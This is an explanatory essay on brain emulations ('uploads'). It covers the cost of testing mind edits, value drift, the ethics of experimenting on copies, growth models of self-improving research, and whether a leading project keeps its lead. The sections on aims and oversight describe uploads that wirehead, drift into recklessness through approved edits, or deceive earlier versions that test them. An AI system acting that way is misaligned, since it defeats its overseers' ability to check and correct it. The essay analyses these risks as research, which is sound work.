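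The length of the third step limits how fast the whole process can go. Suppose the harm from a bad edit shows only after a year of experience, and a project wants to make ten edits, each building on the one before. This takes ten years at human speed, two years at five times human speed, and about 37 days at a hundred times human speed. The last figure assumes that everything in the copies' lives keeps up with them. To test whether an edit makes someone callous or gullible, the copies need people to deal with, and at that speed their only company would be other uploads.

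Testing the ten edits in parallel would be quicker. But two edits that are harmless separately may be harmful together, as drugs sometimes are, and ten edits can be combined in 1,024 ways. The project would have to test at least the final combination for another year.

How many copies does a fair comparison take? Even identical copies have better and worse years, because different things happen to them. The smaller an edit's effect is compared with this ordinary spread, the more copies the project needs to see it. The table uses a standard rule for trials with two equal groups, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The costs assume $40,000 for an hour of an upload's thought, the central estimate in the sceptical memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*

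| Effect of the edit, in standard deviations of the copies' results | Copies in each group | Copies in all | Cost of a year's trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 32 | $11 billion |
| 0.5 | 64 | 128 | $45 billion |
| 0.2 | 400 | 800 | $280 billion |

Detecting rare harms also requires large groups. If an edit drives one in a hundred copies mad, the project must run about 300 edited copies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

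Most edits will fail, so finding a useful one takes more copies and more time. Suppose one candidate in twenty helps by half a standard deviation. Testing all twenty against one shared control group takes 1,344 copies. If the other nineteen have no effect, the project should expect about one such trial in two to turn up a useless edit that looks good by luck. A sensible project would therefore retest the edits that seemed to work, which takes another year of experience.

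At the memo's prices, nobody could afford much of this. Running 128 copies at a hundredfold speed-up would take more than six times the world's forecast stock of AI chips at the end of 2026. But if uploads became a thousand times cheaper to run, the $45 billion trial would cost $45 million, which many firms could afford. So a project would probably have to edit its uploads to make them cheaper to run before it could do much to make them smarter.

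### Does a cheaper upload have to be an understood one?

In their 2008 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed sharply about whether engineers could make uploads a thousand times cheaper without learning how they think. Hanson expected the leading project to try many shortcuts, checking each time that the upload stayed sane. He thought it would easily find efficiency gains of several orders of magnitude at first, but that further gains would soon become hard to find. Yudkowsky replied that someone might copy a whole bird without understanding flight, but that it is a much stronger claim to say she could then make the copy vastly more efficient while still not understanding it (Hanson and Yudkowsky).

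Yudkowsky believed that modifying a brain would be difficult without superhuman intelligence. If it is that difficult, Hanson's thousandfold savings won't be achievable. Yudkowsky also held that any technology able to get such savings out of an upload without driving it insane would be powerful enough to upgrade it.

Some ways to reduce an emulation's computation require no understanding of how it thinks. The largest reduction in the memo, 10- to 50-fold, comes from updating synapses only when signals reach them. Engineers can check the result by briefly running the old and new versions side by side and comparing their neurons. They can also replace a very detailed model of a neuron with a simpler one that sends its neighbours the same signals. For this, they need to know how the neuron responds to its inputs, which they can measure one cell at a time, but not what it contributes to recognising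 a face. Hanson had reductions like these in mind. He explained that his figure of several orders of magnitude was relative to a first emulation that would probably include far more detail than it needed.

But cutting computer memory, which sets the number of chips, by a factor of a thousand would leave too little room to store individual synapses. Engineers would have to work out what whole circuits do and then write smaller programs to replace them. Somebody who understands one of the brain's memory circuits well enough to replace it can probably also design one that holds more, so Yudkowsky's inference looks right for savings of this size.

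Engineers might get round this by training a small artificial network to imitate a circuit, without understanding either of them. That would make the upload cheaper to run but no more intelligent, and the replacement might fail in situations that never came up in training. Engineers could also try training the replacement to outperform the original, and use the trial procedure to check whether it did. Hanson seems right about the first savings in calculation, perhaps a factor of a hundred, and Yudkowsky about the savings in memory that would make uploads cheap.

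They disagreed less about editing minds for ability. Hanson expected uploads in a rich economy to try larger reorganisations of their minds, starting with the easy improvements. Based on his own experience in AI research, he thought the remaining problems would be very hard, though such a wealthy society might still solve them.

Shulman replied in the same exchange that uploads would change the difficulty of the problem. He asked Hanson to imagine spending a hundred years on the relevant literature in eight hours and then splitting into a million copies. That would require a speed-up of about 110,000 times, which no foreseeable hardware could deliver. His point about experiments was better. Neuroscientists can't record every neuron even in a worm, but a working emulation can be stopped, read in full, and run again from the same moment with one thing changed. Neuroscience would therefore become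 easier once uploads existed, though nobody can say how much.

### Would its aims survive?

An edit that makes an upload more intelligent can still be disastrous if it changes what the upload wants. Ordinary experience also changes people's values, but slowly and without anyone editing their brains directly.

The crudest danger is wireheading, in which a mind changes itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it isn't. In Sotala's example, an upload distressed by the deaths of its friends gives itself the delusion that they are all alive, and then sees nothing to repair. Testers might catch such a blatant change, but a series of small ones is harder to notice. An upload might edit itself to worry less, and get more done as a result. Because it is now less worried, it approves a second edit that the original would have wanted to think about. After ten rounds the upload may have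 become reckless, even though each version of it approved the next edit.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, calculated how bad this sort of decline could get. Their agent is an idealised decision-maker that can rewrite itself at every step. It earns between 0 and 1 unit of value per step and discounts the future, so that a unit at the next step is worth only γ units now. Its choices may fall short of the best available by a small amount, ε. At step t, the most it can lose, valued from that step onwards, is

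the smaller of ε / γᵗ⁻¹ and 1 / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the most the agent could obtain is 10 units. Its possible loss starts at 0.01, grows tenfold about every 22 steps, and reaches all 10 units by about step 67. The loss grows because the agent discounts the future. It gives little weight today to a change that will ruin everything in sixty steps, so a slightly careless agent may accept it.

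Other flaws do less damage. With the same ε, an agent that always chooses perfectly can lose at most 0.2 of the 10 units if its aims are slightly wrong, and about 1.7 if its beliefs about the world are slightly wrong. Neither loss grows the longer the agent runs, because it never makes a change that looks bad to it at the time. But an upload would inherit the more damaging flaw, careless choice, from the person it copies.

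These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues stress that agents of this kind won't necessarily do so badly. They also assume that the agent can change anything about itself and that nobody outside can correct it. The steps in their analysis don't correspond to any particular length of time.

*Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) argues on logical grounds that self-modification requires some part of a system to stay fixed while the rest changes. Otherwise nothing determines whether the result is an altered version of the same system or a different one. Perrier notes that ordinary software avoids this problem because its identity depends on things outside the program, such as version records. In his algebra, one operation updates the system and another marks its parts as distinct from each other. If the order of the operations doesn't affect the result, the distinctions survive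 the update. If it does, any description the system builds of itself from those distinctions will usually change as well, unless the differences happen to cancel out. Whether minds work like these operators is an open question, but even if they don't, someone who has edited her own standards can't use the old ones to check the edit.

An upload could also have an outside record, since its saved states can be stored on someone else's disk. The remedy Shulman sketched in 2008 depends on this. The project would restore copies from saved states and have earlier versions of the upload test how learning and editing had affected the values of later ones. His 2010 paper describes the tests more fully, including staged situations and direct inspection of the running software. It also has each copy work only briefly before a fresh one takes over. This would supply the outside correction that Tětek and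 colleagues' agent lacks, and the unedited part that Perrier says self-modification needs.

This remedy depends on which earlier version does the judging. If each version checks only its immediate successor, a long series of acceptable changes can still add up to an unacceptable one. The original should therefore judge every version, but it becomes less able to do so as the edits succeed. It can test a slightly cleverer successor fairly well, but it may have little chance of detecting deception by one that understands the tests better than it does and knows what answers it wants. Inspecting the successor's software helps only if somebody can interpret the results.

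Returning to a saved state also erases whatever the upload has learned since. A project that reverts its uploads every week will never have one with a year's experience of its new mind. Reverting therefore works best for copies doing short, repetitive jobs, and worst for the long trials that a serious redesign requires.

Competition could also undermine caution. Shulman warns that if some edits raise productivity but increase the risk of insanity or changed values, rivals with thin margins may all have to adopt them. A cautious project would lose customers to a reckless one whose uploads seemed fine so far.

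### Experiments on people who are copies

The trial of twenty edits would involve 1,280 edited copies of one person, and Shulman expects most of them to be impaired or mentally ill. Each copy would have to live with its edits for a subjective year so that the project could measure the harm, and then the project would delete it. Shulman considers the ability to delete failures and reuse their hardware essential to making such research feasible.

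In 2008 Yudkowsky called Hanson's search for short cuts "a completely unethical process" and said an economist should at least mention when a company's plan involves torture and murder. Hanson replied that he did not find it obviously wrong to experiment on a willing volunteer or on oneself.

A volunteer's consent resolves fewer ethical questions here than in a drug trial. She agrees before the copying, and 64 copies wake up remembering that they agreed. A copy that is going mad may no longer be able to withdraw, and if one does ask to stop, agreeing would interfere with the researchers' need to see how the harm develops. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) ask whether a contract signed by the original person binds the emulation. They suggest that the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's rules for research on human subjects, would arguably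 cover the emulation as well as the donor.

How bad it is to delete a copy depends on what a person is. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that what matters in survival is psychological continuity. Some people with such views would consider losing a copy no worse than forgetting an evening, if another copy from the night before lives on. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third thought, or leaned toward the view, that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought that he dies. But the survey didn't ask about deleting one of two copies that have lived apart for a year. A project could avoid the dispute by pausing its failed copies and storing them, which takes disk space but no processing.

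A year of misery is harmful under any theory of identity, however. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a principle of analogy for virtual animals. According to BioEdge (2026), the principle is to presume that an emulation may have whatever mental life its original has, and to treat it accordingly. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg gives the example that if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching an emulated mouse's tail. The rule is deliberately cautious because nobody knows how to find out whether software suffers. Extended to human uploads, it would forbid most of the trials described above, or at least require a project to stop each one as soon as a copy was clearly suffering. Researchers would then learn least about the slowest harms, which the long trials are meant to find.

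### Choosing the first person

Every later version descends from the first person scanned, and restoring a saved state only brings back that person's character. Shulman therefore recommends carefully selecting, testing and cultivating early emulations. Feygin and colleagues work out what this might involve, and compare the choice to deciding what sort of god we want.

The project would accept only volunteers, aged 21 to 65, from anywhere in the world. It would exclude anyone with a serious brain injury, certain psychiatric diagnoses or a conviction for violence, as well as the research team and their families, who might feel pressured to take part. It would choose people who are content with their lives, care about others and have little interest in power. Applicants would first write an essay, then take personality tests made tedious to discourage those who weren't committed. The finalists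 would live with the researchers and each other for as long as the project could afford. If possible, the project would upload several people at once, preferably a team of AI safety researchers, so that if one upload went wrong, the others could oppose it.

The proposal's urgency depends on the claim that an emulation will inevitably become superintelligent, which Feygin and colleagues hardly argue for. For instance, they assume an emulation would have a perfect memory from the start, but a faithful copy of a brain would forget things as that brain did, and giving it perfect recall would itself be a difficult edit. Their advice is still reasonable if superintelligence is merely possible, because careful selection costs little compared with a scan.

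Selection is limited because no applicant will have a record of living as software that she can copy and rewrite. The choice of the first American astronauts has been proposed as a model, but NASA could pick from pilots who had already flown high-performance aircraft, which have much in common with spacecraft. The best substitute for such a record would be to run the first upload unedited for a long time and see what sort of person it is before anyone changes it.

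## Would each improvement make the next one faster?

A long run of safe, useful edits would amount to an intelligence explosion only if each gain brought the next one sooner. The simplest gain that could do this is a reduction in the computing an upload needs. If uploads research emulation software and one of their discoveries halves that requirement, the same computers can run twice as many researchers.

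### A model of uploads improving uploads

Shulman described this loop in 2008, in a post included in Hanson and Yudkowsky. He used three quantities:

- s, the research done so far on emulation software, in researcher-years
- h, the computing hardware available to the project
- e, software efficiency, here the number of upload researchers that one unit of hardware can run

At any moment h × e uploads are at work, so research accumulates at the rate

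ds/dt = h·e

Shulman treated hardware as fixed in the short run and said that e depends on s, without saying how. Economists often assume a power law:

e = k·sʳ

Here k is a constant and r is the returns parameter, the number of times efficiency doubles when total research doubles. Doubling total research quadruples efficiency if r = 2 but raises it by only 41% if r = 0.5.

Progress speeds up if the number of researchers grows faster than the amount of work. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before, and there are twice as many uploads to do it. With r = 0.5, the work quadruples while the number of researchers doubles, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. With r = 1, both double, so each doubling takes the same time. With r = 1.2, the work grows only 1.78 times, so each doubling takes 89% as long as the last. Progress can therefore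 accelerate in calendar time even as each improvement requires more work, which *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), a paper on AI improvement, also notes.

To put dates on this, substitute the second equation into the first and divide by s. The proportional growth rate of the research stock is then h·k·sʳ⁻¹. Call its starting value g. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as research accumulates. At r = 1 it stays constant, and efficiency doubles at regular intervals. If r is above 1 it keeps rising. Integrating gives, for any r except 1,

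e(t) = e₀ × [1 − (r − 1)·g·t]^(−r/(r − 1))

For r above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero at time 1/((r − 1)g), when efficiency becomes infinite.

Suppose g is 100% a year, so the project would double its research stock in a year if it kept its starting pace. Efficiency then grows as follows.

| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5-fold | 2.7-fold | 3.8-fold |
| 2 | 2-fold | 7.4-fold | 21-fold |
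| 3 | 2.5-fold | 20-fold | 244-fold |
| 4 | 3-fold | 55-fold | 15,600-fold |
| 5 | 3.5-fold | 148-fold | infinite |

### Why the infinity is not physical

The infinity in year five comes from assuming that r stays above 1 forever. In the example, efficiency has risen a million-fold six months before that point and a trillion-fold 18 days before it. If memory needs fell at the same rate, an upload that started at about 2 petabytes would by then have to fit into 2 kilobytes, roughly a page of text, and would have stopped being a person long before.

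Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, add that researchers must solve some problems in sequence and that hardware speed is limited. They conclude that r must eventually fall below 1, but nobody knows how much progress would come first. Users of the economic model *GATE* (2025) can set the ceiling on AI software efficiency anywhere from 50 times to 100 million times its early-2025 level. In the example with r = 1.2, efficiency would reach the lowest of these ceilings after about 2.4 years and the highest after about 4.8 years.

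Self-improvement is also limited by how long each improvement takes to speed up research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the one for an epidemic. It measures how much further gain a small extra gain produces by improving research, after allowing for the rising difficulty of research. If the number is above 1, gains multiply, but only once per development cycle, however many researchers the project has. For example, if the number is 1.2 and a new version takes three months to build, test and put to work, an extra gain can at most about double in a year. An edit to an upload's mind might need a subjective year of testing, so its cycle could be longer.

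### Can hardware turn a crawl into an explosion?

Shulman claimed that steady doubling requires a very specific match between hardware and returns, because much less hardware would make improvement extremely slow and ten times more would cause an immediate explosion.

In the power-law model, more hardware speeds up progress but doesn't change whether it runs away. The starting rate g is proportional to the amount of hardware h, so ten times the hardware makes everything happen ten times sooner. With r = 1.2, the runaway comes after six months instead of five years. With r = 0.5, efficiency grows 21-fold in four years instead of 3-fold, but each doubling still takes twice as long as the last. Burtsev finds the same in his minimal model, where more computing or more research effort speeds up progress without changing whether the gains amplify themselves.

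Shulman's claim works better if r changes as efficiency improves. Suppose r is 0.5 until efficiency has tripled and 1.5 after that. If g starts at 100%, efficiency takes four years to triple, and the runaway comes six years later. With ten times the hardware, efficiency triples in five months and the runaway comes within a year. The extra hardware only makes the same growth happen faster, but a project with five years of funding would see slow growth without it and a runaway with it.

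Hardware also determines uploads' share of the research workforce. If 5,000 people and 50 uploads are working on the software, doubling its efficiency adds 1% to the workforce. With 5,000 people and 5 million uploads, it nearly doubles the workforce. Buying more computers can therefore make each improvement speed up research more, but whether progress keeps accelerating still depends on r.

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, start from a familiar argument that once computing power equal to a human brain's is cheap, programmers will probably produce human-level AI within two decades, and so before 2060. If the software takes longer, hardware will keep improving in the meantime, and much more computing power will be available when the breakthrough comes.

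For uploads, the starting rate g is the number of uploads doing research divided by the researcher-years already spent. Suppose that reaching the first upload took 10,000 researcher-years, the work of 2,000 people for five years. By the sceptical memo's central estimate, all the AI chips forecast for the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 uploads, which makes g 20% a year. With r = 1.2, the runaway would be 25 years away. If the same effort had produced uploads that needed a thousandth of the computing power, 1% of those chips could run 20,000 of them, g would be 200% a year, and the runaway would be two and a half years away. The feedback loop would therefore be much weaker if uploads arrived early, while each still needed a lot of computing power, than if they arrived later and needed far less.

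Returns could also start high and then fall, as Hanson expected. If r is 1.2 until efficiency has risen a thousandfold and 0.5 afterward, and g starts at 100%, the thousandfold gain takes 3.4 years. The last doubling in that period takes ten weeks, the next takes 33 weeks, and the one after that takes about 15 months. An observer in the third year could not distinguish this growth from the start of a runaway.

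*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls such episodes growth spurts and gives two reasons why they end. First, some components are close to a natural ceiling. A program that already runs at half its maximum speed, for example, can only double its speed. Second, research may improve one component while another limits overall progress. Both could apply to uploads. As an example of the second, if calculation and memory each made up half the cost of running an upload, making calculation free would only halve the total cost.

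### When researchers repeat each other's work

Shulman's equation assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful research. Economists allow for duplicated work by raising the number of researchers to a power λ (lambda) below 1:

ds/dt = (h·e)^λ

With λ = 0.7, doubling the number of researchers produces 1.62 times as much useful research, and ten times the hardware speeds up progress only fivefold. These diminishing returns can prevent a runaway. If efficiency rises as the 1.2th power of useful research, the loop's overall exponent is 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84, which is below 1. From the same starting rate, efficiency then rises about 41-fold in four years instead of 15,600-fold.

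Copies of one upload might duplicate more work than human colleagues do, because their shared training would lead them to try the same ideas first. Yudkowsky illustrates how little extra minds can add with a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat "The World". *New report*, a summary of his 2013 paper on intelligence explosions, lists the example among its topics. Running one upload faster would avoid the duplication, but the hardware would limit its speed.

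Most published values of r already account for duplicated work, because they compare efficiency gains with growth in all research effort, useful or not. For these values, r = λ/β, where β measures how quickly further gains get harder to find. Applying one of them to uploads therefore assumes that copies duplicate each other's work about as much as human researchers do.

### Measured values of r

Nobody can measure r for uploads until they exist, so the evidence comes from other technologies. The best-known study is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues. *From Grind to Grasp* reports that the study found rising research effort and falling research productivity across a range of industries, products and firms. According to Chan and colleagues, fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed substantially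 more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress.

Falling research productivity is compatible with r above 1, and therefore with an explosion. In the example with r = 1.2, each doubling takes 78% more research than the one before, so productivity keeps falling right up to the runaway. Bloom's findings are strong evidence against progress that accelerates with a fixed number of researchers. In agriculture, that number stays fixed unless someone hires more, whereas uploads would do research themselves. Bloom's inputs also include spending on equipment, and Chan and colleagues point out that r is lower if only labour grows.

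Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which works when both rates have been steady. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI training has become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled, which makes r about 1. Their result depends heavily on the efficiency estimate. They also cite an estimate that AI development as a whole becomes ten times as efficient each year, which would make r about 2.1, and another that small-scale training becomes 1.5 times as efficient, which would make r about 0.4.

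*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists earlier estimates by Ege Erdil and colleagues, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Software | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues, 2024 |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden, 2025 |
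| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill, 2025 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill, 2025 |

Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. It compares improvements in AI efficiency with the growth of staff at leading AI companies. Efficiency here means the computing needed to run AI at a fixed level of performance, supplemented by data on training. Efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year and staff 2.4-fold, and the estimate is the ratio of these growth rates in logarithmic units, 0.92 to 0.86.

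All but one of these ranges include 1, and small differences around 1 have large effects. From a starting rate of 100% a year, four years of research raise efficiency 21-fold if r is 0.9 and 276-fold if it is 1.1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes from Erdil's work that returns may be high enough for a runaway, but that the evidence is not conclusive.

The estimates of r may also be biased. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers, which would make the estimates too high. But most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill use the number of people publishing in a field as a stand-in for research labour, and their estimate depends on where they draw the field's boundary.

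Chan and colleagues show how fast a runaway could be if the more favourable estimates hold. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's results across three areas of AI, they get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. If AI did all the research and nothing else held it back, each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling took four and a half months, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months. But the λ is suspicious because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they never got in each other's way. Growing computing power could explain some of that speedup.

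Even with r at about 1, Cunningham and colleagues find that AI research isn't yet speeding itself up enough to sustain an acceleration, because people still do much of the work. They calculate that to sustain one, each extra point on a capability index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks would have to raise research productivity by 15%. They estimate the actual gain at about 9% a point, by taking the fourfold gain that engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported in a survey from using its models and spreading it over the 16 points gained since early 2025. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the gain per point is increasing. In a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's nine economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

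### How far the numbers carry over to brains

We can learn little about uploads from comparing 9% with 15%, because the comparison mostly reflects the amount of research that AI still can't do. From its first day, an upload of a researcher could do every kind of thinking the researcher could.

Tadepalli makes this distinction explicit. In his model, an explosion requires AI to become cheaper to run fast enough and to take over new kinds of research task fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, though he says this is not the probability of an explosion. The first condition, efficiency, was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. Uploads would largely meet the second, except for laboratory work that needs hands, so efficiency matters most for them. Tadepalli's estimate of r is also the closest published match to Shulman's e,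 because it focuses on running costs, and uploads don't need to be trained.

Brains differ from AI models in ways that push r both up and down. AI engineers can replace a model with a completely different one as long as it gives good answers, but emulation engineers have to keep a person sane and recognisable, which rules out many of the changes that made AI more efficient. On the other hand, Hanson expected the first emulation to include unneeded detail, and removing it could bring early returns higher than any in the table, though nobody has measured how much there is to remove.

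The uncertainty about r matters most for the thousandfold saving that would make uploads cheaper than the people they were copied from. Starting from g = 100%, the saving takes 3.4 years if r is 1.2, 6.9 years if r is 1, and about 2,000 years if r is 0.5. It may be impossible at any r if a person can't fit in that little memory.

### Would cleverer uploads design cleverer ones?

Everything in the growth model could happen without any upload becoming more intelligent than its original. The AI theorist Marcus Hutter raises this problem in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) by imagining a whole virtual society being sped up, minds and surroundings together. The inhabitants would notice only that the outside world had slowed down. People outside would see more and more activity they couldn't follow, but it isn't clear that anyone in the society would have become more intelligent.

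Hutter's doubt is fair for an isolated society, but uploads would compete with people, firms and governments still running at ordinary speed. A lawyer who had a month to prepare each answer in a live hearing would have a large advantage, whether or not we call it intelligence. This kind of advantage is what matters for the question of power. Hutter's objection still holds against the claim that uploads would think thoughts no human could. Evidence for that claim has to come from improvements in the quality of thinking.

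Chalmers links each improvement to the next with his proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than its designers, intelligence rises tenfold in about 24 generations. The yearly growth rate rises only if the generations also get shorter.

Chalmers recognises that the thesis could fail. A 10% gain might lead to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, so that all the generations together would add only about 21%. He replies that small differences in ability can make large differences to what people design, and compares Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would have invented nothing of the kind. But Turing did not create anyone more capable than himself. The comparison shows that some differences between people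 matter a lot, but not that the next such difference would be as easy to obtain.

In his 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky looked for historical evidence of how much a mind gains by using its intelligence to become more intelligent. One of his main examples is the evolution of humans from ape-like ancestors. If each step up in intelligence had been much harder than the last, he argues, progress should have slowed, but the fossil and archaeological record doesn't show a slowdown. These gains also came without feedback, since a cleverer ancestor couldn't redesign its own brain. Adding feedback to a process already making steady gains should make the gains compound.

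The inference is weaker than it first appears. *New report* notes that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over the same period, which could have hidden an increase in the difficulty of further improvements. Improvements that are hard for evolution may be easy for engineers, or the reverse. An upload's engineers would start after evolution had taken the easy steps. Also, only a species that has already evolved intelligence can ask how hard it is to evolve, so the fact that humans did may not show that it was easy.

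Hanson preferred a more recent test, the work of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 he was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If tools that improve tools lead to an explosion, this team was well placed to start one. But it never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation is that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community.

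Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's project was not recursive enough. The mouse saved time at the keyboard but didn't change the brain that did the inventing. If a tool affects only a tenth of the work, even a perfect version makes the whole about 11% faster. An upload that edits its own mind could affect all of the thinking, so Engelbart's failure is weak evidence about what an upload could do. Hanson's explanation is a stronger objection, because if improvements to minds also come as thousands of small insights, one project may find too few of them to keep speeding up its own progress.

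In that case, the feedback loop could still operate across a whole industry. Burtsev shows that a group of organisations can be self-amplifying even if none of them is on its own. Suppose that each unit of gain at one project leads to 0.7 units of further gain there and 0.4 at its only rival, and that the same is true in reverse. Each project's gains would die out if it were alone, but the two together produce 1.1 units of further gain for every unit, so their gains grow.

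Sebastian Benthall's objection would apply to the industry too. In *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), he treats intelligence mainly as the ability to predict, and models a mind that updates its beliefs as evidence comes in. Such a mind can edit itself to reason better about the evidence it has. But once it has drawn every conclusion its evidence supports, further editing adds nothing, and it has to collect more data. Self-improvement would therefore become steadily harder, and Benthall thinks policy should focus on who has access to data.

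Benthall's limit is real, but an upload would start far below it. People with the same evidence often reach very different conclusions, and the evidence for many discoveries was available for years before anyone put it together. Mathematics and program design need little new data. An upload could also run experiments on copies of itself, a source of data no human mind has had. The limit would matter sooner in subjects such as medicine, where learning anything new about a drug means giving it to patients and waiting.

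## Could the first group with uploads stay ahead and stay united?

If uploads can speed up their own development, the first project to have them might keep increasing its lead, or its rivals might learn its methods and catch up within months. Hanson, Shulman, Yudkowsky and James Miller, who wrote a guest post for their debate, argued over this for two days in November 2008.

### Many projects and leaky secrets

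Hanson estimates in his opening post, collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky, that the exclusive right to make uploads for less than most human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars, so people would fund long shots. He expects dozens of groups to try once a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars. Most would fail within a decade, and the others would learn from those failures what to avoid. When one succeeded, even with an upload far too expensive to sell, the news would bring enormous investment into the race.

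He couldn't imagine many different ways of emulating a brain. If most projects use similar methods, a rival can adopt a successful one without starting again, so he doubted that the leader could be much more than a year ahead. The leader might also change, since different projects could be the first to build a working upload, the first to sell one, and the first to make them very cheap.

Hanson's historical evidence comes from how innovations spread. Humans gained a vast lead over chimpanzees because useful genes rarely cross between species. Farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because their neighbours could imitate them. He thought a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain once did, but could hardly take over without a powerful cartel or a strong world government.

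Shulman answered that organisations commonly keep technical secrets for at least a few months, and armies keep them for much longer. In his account, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had trouble keeping secrets from the Soviet Union because many nuclear scientists supported Communism. It was better at keeping them from the Nazis. If secrecy depends on insiders' loyalties, a project staffed by copies of one loyal person might leak much less than one staffed by humans.

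An upload's size would also affect how easily it could be stolen. An early upload might fill about 2 petabytes, on the sceptical memo's figures, and would take 18 days to send over a 10-gigabit connection. If engineers shrank it a thousandfold, it would fit on a portable drive, so uploads would become easier to steal as they became cheaper to run. A rival might instead steal only the rules for emulating neurons, which would take up much less space, and scan somebody itself.

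### Does the leader get cheaper research?

Shulman's argument for a lasting lead begins at the point when running an upload of an engineer becomes cheaper than hiring an engineer. Until then, the supply of experts limits the project, and afterwards computing hardware does. Because a few thousand people had been making good progress, he expected millions of copies to go much faster.

Hanson called this "a basic economic confusion". He argued that selling uploads at a profit would make the leader rich, but anyone rich can pay for research. Yudkowsky replied that the leader would pay wholesale prices for upload researchers while everyone else paid retail, and that this advantage would compound as the research made uploads even cheaper.

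Hanson's answer was opportunity cost: if the leader uses an upload for its own research, it gives up the rent a customer would have paid. He added that if buying from yourself were a big advantage, firms would join large cooperatives to do it, whereas conglomerates are usually more efficient when broken up.

Suppose an hour of an upload's work costs $40 in chips and a human expert charges $200. If the leader can rent out every hour at $190, it gives up $190 for each hour it spends on its own research. That is almost as much as hiring a human expert, so its advantage nearly disappears. But the leader may not find enough customers while regulators and buyers are still getting used to uploads, and an hour that nobody would have rented costs it only the $40 for chips.

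The leader's research would still be cheap even with plenty of customers, because a sole supplier has to lower its price for all customers to rent out more hours. Suppose it can rent out a million hours at $190 each, or 1.1 million at $180. The extra 100,000 hours would add only $8 million in revenue, so keeping them for research would cost the leader $80 an hour.

Hanson's principle is sound, but research would be equally cheap for everyone only if rivals could rent the uploads too. Shulman pointed out that the leader would at first be the only one who knew how to make uploads cheaply, and that selling the technology would end this monopoly. Yudkowsky added that many information companies keep their source code private and sell services. A leader could rent uploads to banks and hospitals but not to its rivals. A billion dollars would then buy the leader 25 million hours of research, compared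 with 5 million for a rival that had to hire people.

Miller defended Hanson by arguing that investors will lend a rival firm whatever it needs if it can expect a long-term profit, even though a dollar may achieve more at the firm with cheap uploads. Shulman replied that this works only if lenders trust the courts to enforce their contracts, and if a firm can approach lenders without prompting a government to seize it. A firm that succeeded might also become too powerful for any court to make it repay, so its creditors would have to rely on its honour.

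Miller is right that lack of money need not keep a rival out of the race. But a rival without cheap uploads would need five times the leader's budget to buy the same hours of work, and there may not be enough human experts to hire. Shulman's reply also applies to the leader, which needs to borrow for chips too. Lenders should be especially wary of a borrower that expects to become too powerful for courts to make it repay.

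The leader will have rivals at this stage if falling chip prices made its uploads cheaper than human workers, because every project with a working upload will reach that point at about the same time. If a secret software improvement was responsible, the leader will be alone. Miller's scenario suggests that rivals would at least have warning. He imagined a group renting $300 million of off-peak computing to run an upload at a tenth of human speed. The upload would be commercially useless, but it would lead everyone to expect cheap uploads years before they arrived.

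### What a lead is worth

A lead of a year could be trivial or overwhelming, depending on how fast the technology is improving. If capability doubles every *d* months, a project that is *L* months ahead has an advantage of

2^(L/d)

Capability here can mean the number of uploads that a fixed stock of chips can run.

| Capability doubles every | 1-month lead | 3-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
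| 12 months | 1.06-fold | 1.2-fold | 2-fold |
| 6 months | 1.12-fold | 1.4-fold | 4-fold |
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 2-fold | 16-fold |
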